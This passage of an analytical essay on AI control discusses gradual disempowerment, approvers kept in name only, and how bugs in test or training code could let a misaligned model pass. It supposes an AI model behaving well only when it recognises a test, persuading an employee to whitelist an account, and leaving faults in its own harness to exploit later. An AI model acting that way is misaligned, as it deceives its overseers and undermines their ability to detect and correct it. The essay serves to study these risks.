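People can also knowingly hand authority to AI systems, for sensible reasons, until they have little left. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in AI ability.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well. People influence these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible and more important influence because the systems have always needed human work. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

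If AI does most of the work more cheaply than people, the economy and the government depend on people less. For over a century, about 60% of the United States' national income has gone to labour. If AI reduces this share, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies needs its citizens less, as some governments with large oil revenues do now. People may still vote, but officials have less to lose by ignoring them.

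Competition makes the process hard to resist, because a company that insists on close human oversight is slower than a rival that doesn't, and countries put similar pressure on each other. Solving the problem in one place can also make it worse in another. For example, if the state taxes AI to pay everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend heavily on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and his co-authors say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

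The bookkeeper's firm might begin to lose control when a competitor drops human approval, pays suppliers within minutes and gets a discount. The firm does the same and moves the bookkeeper to other work. Five years later, nobody there can do the accounts by hand. The stop command still works perfectly, but stopping the agent would cost the firm £50,000 in missed payments and penalties, so managers put up with any fault that costs less than that.

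Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They recommend giving agents more scope only where there is evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them safely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss the worry that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility for the harm they do. A firm may be tempted to keep an approver in name only, who fills such a gap by taking the blame. The Straits Times reports that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone".

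Gradual disempowerment is a forecast supported mostly by plausible mechanisms and historical parallels. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, explicitly or not. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed many people, much of that dependence would remain. Governments could also reduce the competitive pressure on firms by requiring all of them to keep having humans approve large payments. Competitive pressure between countries would be harder to reduce, since no government can impose such a rule on its rivals.

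The scenario is also about more than human control of an AI system. Most people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every agent obeyed its owner perfectly. Bug-free software would not prevent this, because the agents would be working as their owners intended.

### Where faulty software still matters

Defenders of the strict claim can answer that the model's aims and the overseers' judgement both depend on software. Developers use training code to align a model and test code to measure how aligned it is, so a bug in either could leave them with a misaligned model that looks aligned. For example, a test program might discard every run that crashes, and those might be the runs in which the model tried something forbidden.

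Suppose one model in ten is misaligned, a safety test catches 90% of misaligned models, and aligned models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1.1% chance of being misaligned. If there is also a 20% chance that a bug makes the test pass every model, that figure rises to about 3%, even though the developer sees the same passing result.

The GPT-2 bug and the error that exposed Claude's reasoning during training partly support this reply. But neither is known to have hidden a dangerous model, and correct test code can't help with a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

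Overseers can judge only what their tools show them. Participants in both studies did much better when they had a reliable outside signal, a failed check in one study and the correct answer in the other. A statement that comes directly from the bank could give the bookkeeper such a signal. But if a bug drops some payments from that statement, even a careful bookkeeper won't notice that they're missing.

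Software can also make an agent less persuasive. A harness could limit the length and speed of the agent's messages to an approver, as the researchers did with their AI. The approver could still be persuaded, because even the restricted AI moved opinion by nearly ten points.

Still, a tool can be free of bugs and give people very little useful information. In the coding study, the checks ran as their designers intended, and participants missed 43 defects. Making the checks more thorough would have helped participants more than making them bug-free. Other remedies are partly or wholly outside software. Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that make people pause at important decisions, training to recognise fatigue, and regular rotation of reviewers. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills.

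Nobody can yet confirm that a model is aligned, but some software limits work whether or not it is. For example, a payment system that pays only listed accounts will refuse an unlisted one, whatever the agent's goals or arguments. If an employee can add accounts to the list, the agent may try to persuade that employee to add one. The firm can make this harder by requiring approval from a second person who checks the account with the supplier and never sees the agent's messages.

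These replies are weakest against gradual disempowerment. People who can reliably withdraw an AI's permissions can take back authority, but they also have to want it back and be able to afford the change.

### Correct software as one condition among several

The misconfigured tests and the 737 MAX show that correct software isn't enough to keep control. To show that it's unnecessary, critics would have to show that people can count on keeping control when the programs they rely on are faulty. That might be true in many situations if the model were aligned, but people would need to know that it was.

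Suppose the yearly chance of losing control is 0.1% with an aligned AI and correct software, 1% with an aligned AI and faulty software, 10% with a misaligned AI and correct software, and 50% with a misaligned AI and faulty software. With these invented figures, correct software lowers the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points if the AI is aligned and by 40 points if it is misaligned. The more likely the AI is to be misaligned, the more correct software reduces the risk.

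| Chance that the AI is misaligned | Yearly risk with correct software | Yearly risk with faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 50% | about 5% | about 26% |

Correct software cuts the risk to a fifth or less in every row, and it prevents the most harm when people know least about the model's aims. But a developer with faulty software and a 1% chance of misalignment is safer than one with correct software and a 50% chance. If those were the real figures, a developer in the bottom row would reduce the risk more by making the model's alignment nearly certain than by removing every bug.

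The table treats the two problems as independent, but they may not be. AI systems now write much of the software that developers use, and a misaligned model that worked on its own harness could leave faults in it to exploit later.
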